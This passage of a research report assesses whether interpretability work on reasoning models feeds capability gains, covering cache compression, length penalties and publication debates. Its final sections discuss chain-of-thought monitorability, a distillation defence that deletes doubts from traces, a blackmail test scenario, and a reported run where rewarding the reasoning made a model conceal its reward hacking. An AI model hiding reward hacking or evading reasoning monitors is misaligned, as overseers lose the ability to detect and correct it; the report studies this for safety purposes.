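Eviction keeps nothing of the tokens it deletes, and the model has not been trained to work with gaps in its cache. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write its own compressed record. After each block of 512 tokens, the model processes up to 256 pause tokens, which produce no text but can attend to the whole block. The software then deletes the block's keys and values and keeps those of some of the pause tokens, on average 128 per layer. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, so the model learns to store whatever helps it predict later tokens. The written trace remains ordinary, readable text.

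The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base in this way and compared it with a copy trained on the same data with a full cache. On 446 competition problems, AbridgeKV scored 43.0% and the full-cache model 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The traces were about equally long. This is stronger evidence than most in the field, because the test set is large and the comparison model was trained on the same data.

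The researchers halved the number of pause tokens kept at one layer at a time and measured how much prediction suffered. They then used these measurements to give more space to six layers where the loss was large and less to twelve where it was small, and retrained the model. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points over an equal split. They also tried a split based on attention patterns in the uncompressed model, but it was no better than an equal one. It gave extra space to early layers where halving the tokens had done little harm. Attention patterns in the uncompressed model were therefore misleading about which layers needed more space after compression.

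A further analysis tested what the pause tokens store. The researchers planted a four-digit number in a trace and asked the model for it up to eight blocks later. The model recalled it in 73% of cases, but never when the researchers removed the pause tokens for the block containing the number. The full-cache model recalled it in 98% of cases. This analysis helps explain the method but played no part in its design. The largest measured gain, 6.2 points, came from an engineering choice to number the pause tokens as if they sat inside the block they replace.

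### Memory saved and time saved

A smaller cache speeds up a single request only slightly. The larger gains come from fitting more requests on the same GPU. The table gives speeds relative to a full cache.

| Method | Few requests at once | Many requests at once | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: R-KV, 1,024 tokens | 1.2× (one request) | 9.2× | Tokens per second |
| Ramachandran and colleagues: ThinKV, 1,024 tokens | 1.5× (eight requests) | 28× | Tokens per second |
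| Su and colleagues: LongFlow, 3,200 tokens | – | 11.8× | Tokens per second |
| Du and colleagues: RLKV, 40% reduction | – | 1.6× | Time to finish MATH-500 |
| Cai, Yang and colleagues: AbridgeKV | 1.05× (one), 1.4× (eight) | 3.2× | Tokens per second for few requests, time to finish a problem for many |

The models, output lengths and GPUs differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. More importantly, tokens per second is a good guide to running time only if the model writes as many tokens as before, and often it does not. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that R-KV, with 25% of the cache, lengthened MATH-500 responses by 38.8% on one distilled R1 model and 79.0% on another. If a method doubles the tokens per second but lengthens responses by 79%, the overall speedup is only 2 / 1.79, or about 1.1.

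Cai, Yang and colleagues found the same effect on their competition problems. With R-KV limiting the cache to 4,096 tokens, the model was nearly as accurate as with the full cache, but it wrote 40% more tokens and took longer to finish a problem. Their adaptation of R-KV required all heads to keep the same tokens, so a better-tuned version might be faster. Ramachandran and colleagues found that eviction lengthened traces only a little, while quantization made them up to 5.1 times as long. Compression that saves memory therefore does not necessarily save time or money.

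### Older eviction methods on reasoning models

A benchmark from December 2025 casts doubt on whether methods designed for reasoning are better than older ones. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared several eviction methods on eight sets of questions. Two attention-based methods did best on reasoning models. One was H2O, from 2023, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total. The other was SnapKV, which the researchers had adapted to keep compressing during generation. With room for 512 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 scored as follows:

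| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70 | 46 |
| SnapKV, adapted | 72 | 41 |
| H2O | 61 | 36 |
| R-KV | 17 | 2 |

R-KV did better in other comparisons. In the LongFlow experiments, R-KV generally had the highest average accuracy when the cache held 2,400 or 3,200 tokens. In the AbridgeKV experiments, H2O lost about 20 points on a 60-problem subset, while R-KV with a 4,096-token cache lost about one point on the full set.

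The benchmark's settings probably explain much of the conflict. Its main tests allowed only 128 to 512 tokens in the cache, less than R-KV needed in its own paper, and stopped every response at 2,048 tokens. Even with a full cache, the model scored only 46% on MATH-500, compared with about 80% in papers that allowed longer responses. A tight response limit also penalises any method that lengthens the trace. Adapted SnapKV still led in a further test with a 1,024-token cache, under most of the longer response limits, so the tightest settings don't fully explain the result. A simple attention rule that predates reasoning models can outperform one designed for them, at least with small caches and short answers.

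### From research code to serving software

Eviction is harder in practice because serving software stores the cache in fixed-size blocks, and deleting scattered tokens leaves holes in them. Ramachandran and colleagues found that moving the remaining tokens together could make R-KV up to 37 times slower per token. ThinKV instead writes new tokens into the holes. RLKV and AbridgeKV avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance how much each head or layer keeps.

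Most of these methods have at least some working code for realistic conditions. R-KV and RLKV adapt their methods to SGLang, and ThinKV and AbridgeKV test theirs in vLLM. SGLang and vLLM are widely used open-source programs for running language models. NVIDIA has also released KVPress, a library with more than 20 compression methods, which Liu and colleagues extended for their benchmark. However, KVPress is meant for research, and the SGLang and vLLM versions are the researchers' own modifications rather than standard features.

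Companies clearly take an interest in these methods, since ThinKV has co-authors at NVIDIA, LongFlow at ByteDance and AbridgeKV at Microsoft. But none of these papers reports that a company uses the method to serve customers, so the evidence for adoption is weaker than for MiniMax's CISPO.

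## Comparison with black-box engineering

Engineers can shorten reasoning without studying a model's internals. They can penalise long answers, cap the trace's length, ban certain words or train the model on its own shortest correct answers. These black-box methods often save as many tokens as the interpretability-based ones, and they account for most of the adoption that companies have documented. When researchers have tested both kinds on the same model and questions, the interpretability-based method has sometimes done better, usually by a small margin.

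### Length penalties

A length penalty makes the reward depend on the number of tokens as well as the answer. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for n tokens" to each question, with n between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The reward was

r = 1[correct] − α · |n − length|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. On maths, the trained model's average error in length was about 3%.

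This version uses the full budget even on easy questions. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a ceiling:

r = 1[correct] · clip(α · (n − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer now gets a reward of 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same model trained with a 4,000-token context but no length control.

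*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a penalty with no fixed target. It compares responses to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets λ, and a wrong one gets λ or 0, whichever is lower. If the responses range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, a correct one gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens and −0.5 at 6,000. A wrong one gets 0 up to 4,000 tokens and a growing penalty after that. The penalty could slow early training, so the team introduced it only later in the run.

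The crudest length penalty produces the largest savings. In *DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. They attribute the loss of accuracy in earlier attempts at this to the training algorithm. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half the questions received zero reward, mostly because they were too long, so those questions provided no signal. To fix the algorithm, they normalised rewards over the whole batch, raised the upper clipping limit and replaced questions on which every response got the same reward.

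The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 then wrote 69% fewer tokens on five maths tests, and its average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. Liu and colleagues found that more elaborate penalties, including L1-Max, shifted the balance between accuracy and length but gave no overall improvement when used with the same training recipe.

Penalties can also do damage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that rewarding the shortest trace drove reasoning to zero. A second design, which penalised deviations in both directions, cut reasoning by 60% but lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training with a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the benefit of longer reasoning. Appending "Wait" to such a model's traces made it spend more tokens without restoring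 that benefit.

### Budget forcing and banned words

Budget forcing controls the length of a model's reasoning while the model runs. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the software ends the reasoning early by inserting the closing tag, or prolongs it by blocking that tag and appending "Wait". In one example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the added "Wait" and finds three. Prolonging the reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two questions.

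*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that repeatedly adding "Wait" helped inconsistently, and that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from low scores under tight length caps. Such caps often cut the model off mid-calculation. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with budget forcing applied to the model they had trained it from. L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

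NoWait does the reverse and bans such words (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*). The list of banned words, compiled from QwQ-32B's traces, includes "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". NoWait lowers these tokens' scores so far that the model almost never picks them, though it can still check its work in other words. The method requires control over output probabilities but not access to activations.

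QwQ-32B used 25% fewer tokens across three maths competitions, and its average accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.3%. However, the traces used to build the word list came from one of those competitions. The saving was only 13% to 16% on Qwen3-32B, and a small vision-language model lost 7.25 points on one test of visual reasoning.

### Training on the shortest correct answers

A model's answers to the same question vary in length. A developer can therefore sample several, keep the shortest correct one and fine-tune the model on it, as *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared training on the shortest of ten traces, the longest and a random one. Training on the shortest produced the most concise model, with similar accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

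*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) reports the largest test. In each of two rounds, Qwen3.5-9B answered about 3,000 problems four times each, with a limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Lorup then fine-tuned it on the two shortest correct answers to each problem, plus a small share of answers the model derived again after reading its own attempts. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training. The test was large enough to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point.

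Lorup also forced an answer every 2,048 tokens to find when each trace's answer stopped changing. About 86% of the reasoning tokens saved by the training came after that point, so the training had removed mostly redundant text, although nobody had identified which sentences were redundant.

When Lorup let unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original. The same training method saved only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B, perhaps because that model was already less verbose.

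These results complicate an argument for steering. In the VERS experiments, fine-tuning on steered traces cut token use by a third, but fine-tuning on unsteered traces did not. Lorup achieved a similar saving on a related model without steering. The two recipes differ in several ways, including the number of rounds, so it is unclear why unsteered traces worked in only one of them.

### Effort settings in released models

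OpenAI does not explain how it built its effort settings, but other developers describe similar controls. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its model with both of L1's reward functions, for about 300 steps on the exact-length version and 100 on the maximum-length version. L1 had appeared three months before the report, so a published black-box method can reach a company's model quickly.

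The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a penalty that grows more slowly as a response gets longer:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curve's shape. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 at x = 3, 4 at x = 8 and 6 at x = 15. Each further increase of 2 in the penalty takes a larger increase in x, so the model has a strong incentive to be quick on easy requests and a weaker one to cut short a hard task.

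The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an explicit effort input with a linear length penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses an exponential token penalty to control effort. Effort settings with the same name may not be equivalent. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares settings across commercial models and keeps each model's own meanings for them.

### Tests on the same model and questions

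Vitenko ran the widest comparison between steering and simpler methods, using Qwen3-1.7B. SEAL is another steering method, and DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer.

| Method | Uses activations | Tokens saved, 400 MATH questions | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved, 128 competition problems | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | Yes | 32.2% | −3.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
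| VERS, half strength | Yes | 29.8% | −1.6 | 11.7% | −5.6 |
| SEAL (tuned for MATH only) | Yes | 18.6% | −1.8 | 3.7% | −4.3 |
| Word ban at the points VERS steers | No | 24.8% | −2.6 | 12.6% | −6.5 |
| Word ban everywhere | No | 30.5% | −5.1 | – | – |
| DEER | No | 37.6% | −2.9 | 7.6% | −2.2 |

At half strength, VERS saved more tokens than the targeted word ban on the MATH questions and scored 1.0 point higher, though the difference in score could be chance. On competition problems with Qwen3-8B, the ban saved slightly more tokens than VERS (13.1% against 11.1%) and lost slightly less accuracy. DEER saved the most tokens on MATH. Asking for a concise solution is also a strong baseline. On MATH-500, this prompt saved 23.9% of tokens, less than VERS, but it also lowered accuracy by less (1.75 points).

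Steering did better in a test of what to do once an answer seems settled. Vitenko waited until four trial answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer immediately scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue, and closing the reasoning so that the model could write its own answer scored 3.9 points lower. Continuing with VERS removed 75% of the remaining reasoning and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7. Stopping on agreement was also risky in Lorup's experiments, where ending the original model's traces after three matching answers lowered scores by 2.4 to 9.2 points.

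Probes do not consistently outperform confidence rules. Tan and colleagues compared a probe with an entropy rule for mode selection on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, in tests that somewhat disadvantaged the probe. On GSM8K, the probe saved 17% of tokens and the entropy rule saved 11%. On GPQA Diamond, the probe saved 3% and the entropy rule saved 21%. Accuracy stayed within a point of full reasoning in all four cases.

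Assigning credit by each step's importance has shortened reasoning traces more than uniform length penalties have. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a penalty spread evenly over a trace with one weighted by each step's estimated progress. On a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, both averaged 53.4% accuracy, but the model used 3,486 tokens with the weighted penalty and 4,676 with the even one. ThoughtFold and interventional step credit also shortened traces more than a penalty on the whole response did.

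No published test appears to compare steering or a correctness probe with a well-tuned length penalty, such as DLER's, on the same model and questions. This is the most important gap because length penalties are the method developers report using.

### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

DLER cut the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1's tokens on MATH by 59%, and Manifold Steering cut them by 42%. These reductions are not directly comparable. The unmodified model scored 93.6% in the DLER experiments and 88.2% in the steering experiments, and the two papers set different limits on response length, which affect both accuracy and token counts.

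The methods also require different amounts of computation to set up. DLER's 450 training steps used at least 3.7 million responses (450 steps × 512 questions × 16 responses per question), while steering leaves the weights unchanged. A company serving millions of users can spread the cost of training over many requests, but someone running an open model at home may prefer the steering vector.

Zhu and Li survey dozens of methods tested on varying combinations of models and benchmarks, and note that most papers leave out running time because it depends on the hardware. One proposed metric, A²/T, combines accuracy A (in percent) and average tokens T. But the usefulness of such a score depends on how much accuracy a user is willing to give up. For example, a method with 70% accuracy at 400 tokens scores 12.3, ahead of one with 90% accuracy at 700 tokens, which scores 11.6, though few users would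 accept that trade on important questions.

### Three tests for each family

The table shows, for each family of methods, whether it beats a black-box baseline, whether the idea arose earlier or independently, and whether a released model's developers report using it in the model's technical report.

| Finding | Method and gain | Beats a black-box baseline? | Earlier or independent origin? | Reported use in a released model |
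|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for backtracking, reflection and length | Steering: often 20–40% fewer tokens on standard maths | Sometimes, against word bans; untested against strong length penalties | Partly: budget forcing and NoWait target the same behaviour through words | None known |
| Activations predict whether an answer is right | Probe-based stopping: about 25% fewer tokens with little loss | Not consistently | Yes: confidence and agreement rules need no probe | None known |
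| Some steps matter more than others | Pruning by attention: 39–56% fewer tokens | Yes, but most of the saving comes from cutting the end of the trace | Partly: training on the shortest correct answers needs no step scores | None known |
| Later text attends to key tokens | Attention-based credit: 2–4 points on maths | Yes, against random tokens; untested against rollouts | Partly: *VinePPO* assigned step credit earlier | None known |
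| Uncertain tokens mark forks in reasoning | Entropy control: gains from none to 11 points | Mixed, and the signal itself needs no internals | Yes: MiniMax found the related clipping fault through ablations | CISPO, in two generations of MiniMax models |
| Weights follow simple paths in training | Extrapolation: up to 6.1 times fewer steps on one small model | Yes, against ordinary training | Unclear | None known |
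| Attention shows which tokens a model reuses | Cache compression: half the memory or less, near-normal accuracy on standard maths | Not applicable; older attention rules sometimes do better | Yes: H2O and SnapKV came first | None known |

No family clearly passes all three tests. Attention-based credit assignment has the best experimental support, and entropy research has the closest link to adoption, although CISPO does not depend on measuring entropy. Examples may still exist where this report says "none known".

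The cache row shows another way to reach the same goal. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduced the main part of its cache to about a quarter of the size of its predecessor's by sharing keys and values between layers and storing them in a 4-bit format. The developers built these savings into the architecture and training, so there is no need to work out which parts of a finished cache can be discarded.

### Could interpretability speed up discovery?

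*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists better training and inference among the field's goals, but notes that developers do not need to understand a model's mechanisms to make it capable. Studying a model's internals may still lead researchers to methods that do not use them. If interpretability mainly supplies ideas, comparing finished methods will underestimate its contribution.

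In DLER, Liu and colleagues examined the roughly 1% of tokens that clipping removed from training and found many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They cite research on forking tokens to explain why a higher clipping limit helps. But they took that limit from DAPO, which predates the research, so the research explained an existing remedy rather than leading to it.

The work on adapters is a better, though modest, example. Zhu and colleagues correctly predicted from their analysis of weight updates that PiSSA would not outperform plain LoRA, so a developer who trusted the analysis could have skipped the PiSSA training runs.

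Dated records showing that a finding came first and changed what engineers tried next would be stronger evidence than a citation alone. A controlled trial would be better still. Two teams could get the same model, compute and target for token savings, but only one would see the interpretability results. Comparing how many training runs each team needed would measure the speed-up directly. Independent discovery limits any such effect. If engineers would have reached the same method three months later without the finding, the finding brought it forward by at most three months.

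## Whether spillover from this research is unusually high

Interpretability researchers who work on safety have reason to care about spillover because they must decide what to study and publish. Findings about reasoning models seem to quickly become engineering methods, but there is much less evidence that they have improved the capabilities of leading models more than other interpretability work has.

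### The debate over publishing

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no general rule can settle whether their field should publish its findings about how networks work. The decision depends on how much a finding helps safety and how easily others could use it to build stronger models. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first sharing findings with high potential to advance capabilities among a few trusted people and organisations. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless papers would not prove that a sixth, more important one was safe.

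Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for keeping more interpretability research private. He thought researchers were not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, but would probably reach those insights before they understood models well enough to make them safe. He therefore wanted a network of researchers who would share results with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepted that this would slow the research down.

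Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote *Thought Branches*, opposed secrecy because he wanted interpretability to grow into a large academic field. He thought the choice of what to research mattered more than the decision to publish. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. That describes a steering vector tuned only to save tokens, but clearly not resampling, which helps explain how a model reached its answer.

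Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also favor openness in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They sort the risks of mechanistic interpretability into four groups: false confidence, tools that fail in deployment, misuse by attackers, and resources diverted from other safety work. Capability spillover is not one of the four. They acknowledge that the research is dual-use, since explaining how a model refuses dangerous requests can help someone bypass the refusal. But they see this as a reason to disclose findings carefully, not to restrict the research, because openness lets others check results and find failures.

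### H3 as a precedent

The standard example of spillover predates reasoning models. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Later that year, other researchers drew on this work to design H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model architecture that replaces most attention with a state-space model. They used simple recall tasks, of the kind induction heads solve, to identify what earlier state-space models lacked.

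H3 was meant to handle long texts. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length N, while H3's grows roughly with N log N. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies attention's computation by 100 and H3's by about 13. The paper introducing Hyena, a follow-up architecture, also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, treats it as proof that understanding a model can lead to better designs. The post predicts that neither architecture will speed up AI much, but takes the risks of publishing more seriously because of them. A commenter, apparently Chan, disagreed that H3 should change anyone's mind. Other researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but to the commenter's knowledge, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Few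 attempts to build extra structure into neural networks survive once models grow, with exceptions such as attention and residual connections. Another commenter in the wider debate went further and said that this kind of research had had almost no effect on capabilities.

Interpretability has produced few capability gains so far, but that may not last. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that it had not done much for safety either, and that better tools would probably help both. If the gains have been small because the tools are weak, they could grow as the tools improve.

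### Why reasoning research might spill over more

A finding about which sentence moved a model towards the right answer is closer to a training method than a finding about how a model recalls a fact, which doesn't show an engineer what to change in training. This is because GRPO already rewards or penalises the tokens in that sentence. Li and colleagues needed only to multiply the advantage at selected tokens to turn their attention analysis into a training recipe.

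Ideas are also easy to test in maths and programming. Because a program checks the answers, a small team can try a new credit assignment rule on a small model and learn within a few hundred training steps whether accuracy rises. But quick testing helps engineers who know nothing about a model's internals just as much, and it may make interpretability less valuable by making trial and error a good substitute for understanding.

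The third argument for unusually high spillover is speed. *Thought Anchors* appeared in mid-2025. By the end of the year, Ramachandran and colleagues had used two of its measures to design a compression method, and Li and colleagues had cited it as background for theirs. But H3 also followed the work on induction heads by less than a year, so speed alone does not set reasoning research apart.

### Why the difference may be small

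Many of the findings with the clearest link to capability came from teams trying to improve capability. Alibaba's Qwen team helped identify forking tokens, and MiniMax found the clipping fault in its own training runs. The field's spillover looks high if this work counts as interpretability, but excluding it removes the largest accuracy gains and CISPO, the best-documented case of adoption. These examples are weak support for the view that safety researchers should publish less, because the companies would have done the work anyway.

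The remaining gains, such as those from attention-based credit and extrapolating training runs, are mostly small or come from small models. Chan's point about scale applies to them, since a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one or duplicate something a larger company's recipe already does. Training on forking tokens did help larger models more, but that method needs no access to activations or attention.

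### Probes as a source of reward

Other branches of interpretability can feed into training just as directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to train a model to make fewer false statements. Checking a long answer for errors normally requires a strong language model with web search, which is too expensive to run on every response in reinforcement learning.

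Prasad and colleagues ran those checks only once, to produce training labels. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the factual claims and looked them up. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether a claim was false.

When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a correction that scores low on any of the three gets a low reward. Scoring each response this way cost about one-ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini.

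The full system reduced false claims by 58% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. That figure depends on running the probes alongside the trained model and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. Of the 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, even the untrained model made about 31% fewer false claims. Much of the benefit therefore came from using probes while the model runs. All of these results come from tests on one model.

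This example weakens the argument that easily checked rewards make reasoning research special. Where a program can check the answer, developers already have a reward that is easy to compute. A probe adds more where checking takes more work, as it does for factual claims in long answers. Better factual accuracy also improves both safety and capability, so it is hard to classify this work as one or the other.

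The two branches also overlap. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on the original model, then used them on the trained model to pick the best correction. They expected this to work partly because of Ward and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning reuses representations already in a base model.

Some interpretability techniques may even reduce capability. In the 2023 debate, the researcher Stephen Casper noted that forcing a network into a simpler or more modular form usually makes it perform worse. A comparison between reasoning research and "other interpretability" therefore depends heavily on which other work it includes.

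### What a fair comparison would need

H3, *Features as Rewards* and the methods built on reasoning research are known cases of spillover. People noticed them because their link to capability was visible, so nobody can calculate a rate of spillover from them. A fair comparison would start with all the papers in each branch over some period, including those that led to nothing, and follow each paper for the same length of time.

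Whether spillover from reasoning research is unusually high depends on what we count. Suppose 100 papers on reasoning lead to ten published methods, and 100 papers on factual recall lead to two. By that count, reasoning research has five times as much spillover. But if one company adopts a factual-recall method and none adopts a reasoning method, counting adoptions reverses the ranking. The comparison also depends on how much each method improves a large model and how much sooner the method arrived because of the research.

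A citation study could provide the first count but not the rest, because a citation does not show that a method depended on the finding, and companies may use methods without publishing them.

The comparison should also include safety, because a branch with high spillover might still be worth publishing if it helped safety even more. One participant in the publication debate proposed measuring every technique on both general capability and a safety task, such as detecting hidden malicious behaviour. On present evidence, reasoning research plausibly produces published methods at a higher rate than most interpretability research does, but the claim that it has done more to advance leading models is not well supported.

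### Studying reasoning that hides its causes

The same step-by-step analysis that supports credit assignment also helps researchers study unfaithful reasoning, in which a trace leaves out something that affected the answer. When Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers, it wrote "Wait" 30% less often. They call such unfaithfulness "nudged reasoning", because the hidden information influences many small decisions, including whether to backtrack.

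They also applied the approach to hiring. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, grouped the sentences by meaning, and resampled to find how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Among the reasons that pushed strongly towards rejection, one of the most common was that the candidate was overqualified. By comparing how often each reason appeared for different names, they could trace part of a bias that the model did not state.

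Their work also improves on a common safety experiment, in which researchers insert a sentence into a trace to see whether it changes the model's behaviour. In a blackmail scenario, inserted sentences had no visible effect on the next part of the reasoning in about a quarter of cases when researchers wrote them by hand or took them from other traces, compared with 11% when the model itself had generated them at that point. Some of the sentences it generated eliminated the blackmail entirely. Earlier experiments with handwritten sentences may therefore have underestimated how much the written reasoning matters.

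None of this needed a more capable model, and it does little to make a company's models faster or more accurate. The research that inspired efficiency methods also benefits safety directly.

### Thought anchors against distillation

A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's reasoning ability, often without its safety training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) uses thought anchors to make published traces worse as training data. Earlier defences changed how the model chose its words, which often produced repetitive or ungrammatical text that a competitor could filter out.

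The TARS method edits a reasoning trace after the model has finished it. It scores each sentence using receiver heads, which takes one pass through the model, then deletes a limited number of high-scoring sentences and leaves the final answer unchanged. It first removes sentences that express uncertainty, make plans or check earlier work, because they direct the reasoning without adding facts or calculations. This is nearly the reverse of pruning by attention, which keeps the high-scoring steps.

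Hartman and colleagues first tested whether a student model learns to attend to the same sentences as its teacher. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 and had both models score the sentences of 128 maths traces. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.70 before training to 0.78 after, and the number of sentences shared by their top fives rose from roughly 2.5 to 2.9. Training brought the student closer to the teacher, but the two already agreed on most of the ranking, so much of the agreement must come from the text itself or from what language models have in common.

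TARS consistently made distillation less effective in tests with two teacher models and four student models. It can slow the spread of capability, including to people who would remove safeguards. It also protects a company's commercial position and would make it harder for outside researchers to train the small models they use for much of their work. It makes oversight harder too, because it deletes doubts and changes of plan, which are among the things a reader would most want to see. The provider still has the full trace, but customers and outside auditors may not.

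### Whether shorter traces are harder to monitor

Developers increasingly use one language model to read another's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor in this way. Methods that shorten reasoning could therefore weaken this safeguard, whether or not they came from interpretability research.

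The effect probably depends on what the method removes. Text written after the model has settled on an answer may be of little use to a monitor. In the experiments by Boppana and colleagues, such text could even mislead a monitor, because the model kept writing as if the question were still open. Suppressing backtracking everywhere is riskier. If a model writes "Wait" less often when a hidden hint influences it, a developer who removes most of the "Waits" also removes that clue to the hint's influence.

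The most direct evidence comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They describe three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because of training that compressed its traces. They then gave each model further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

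I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If reading the trace makes one outcome 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, so the trace has provided about 0.37 nats of information. Monitorability improved in all three models. Compression can thus do damage, but developers may be able to repair some of it. The result does not measure how much harm steering or pruning would do, since those methods remove different text.

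Trace length is not the only factor in monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their layers several times per token, which lets them do more computation without writing anything. When the researchers doubled the number of loops from four to eight, changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in trace length. But trace length stayed fairly stable on most tasks, and there were only 32 comparisons, so the study cannot rule out a moderate effect of length. It also provides little evidence about training that deliberately cuts a trace in half.

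Monitorability is also declining for broader reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write in their reasoning, two indirect measures of monitorability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that base models that predict text better later do more without written reasoning.

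Tests of released and forthcoming models also show monitorability declining. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The causes OpenAI identified would operate even if nobody had published a steering vector, so interpretability research probably accounts for little of the decline.

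### Training on internal signals

Credit assignment raises a separate concern, because it changes how the reward acts on the reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example of what can go wrong from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, Google let the reward depend on the model's reasoning as well as its output. Signs of reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

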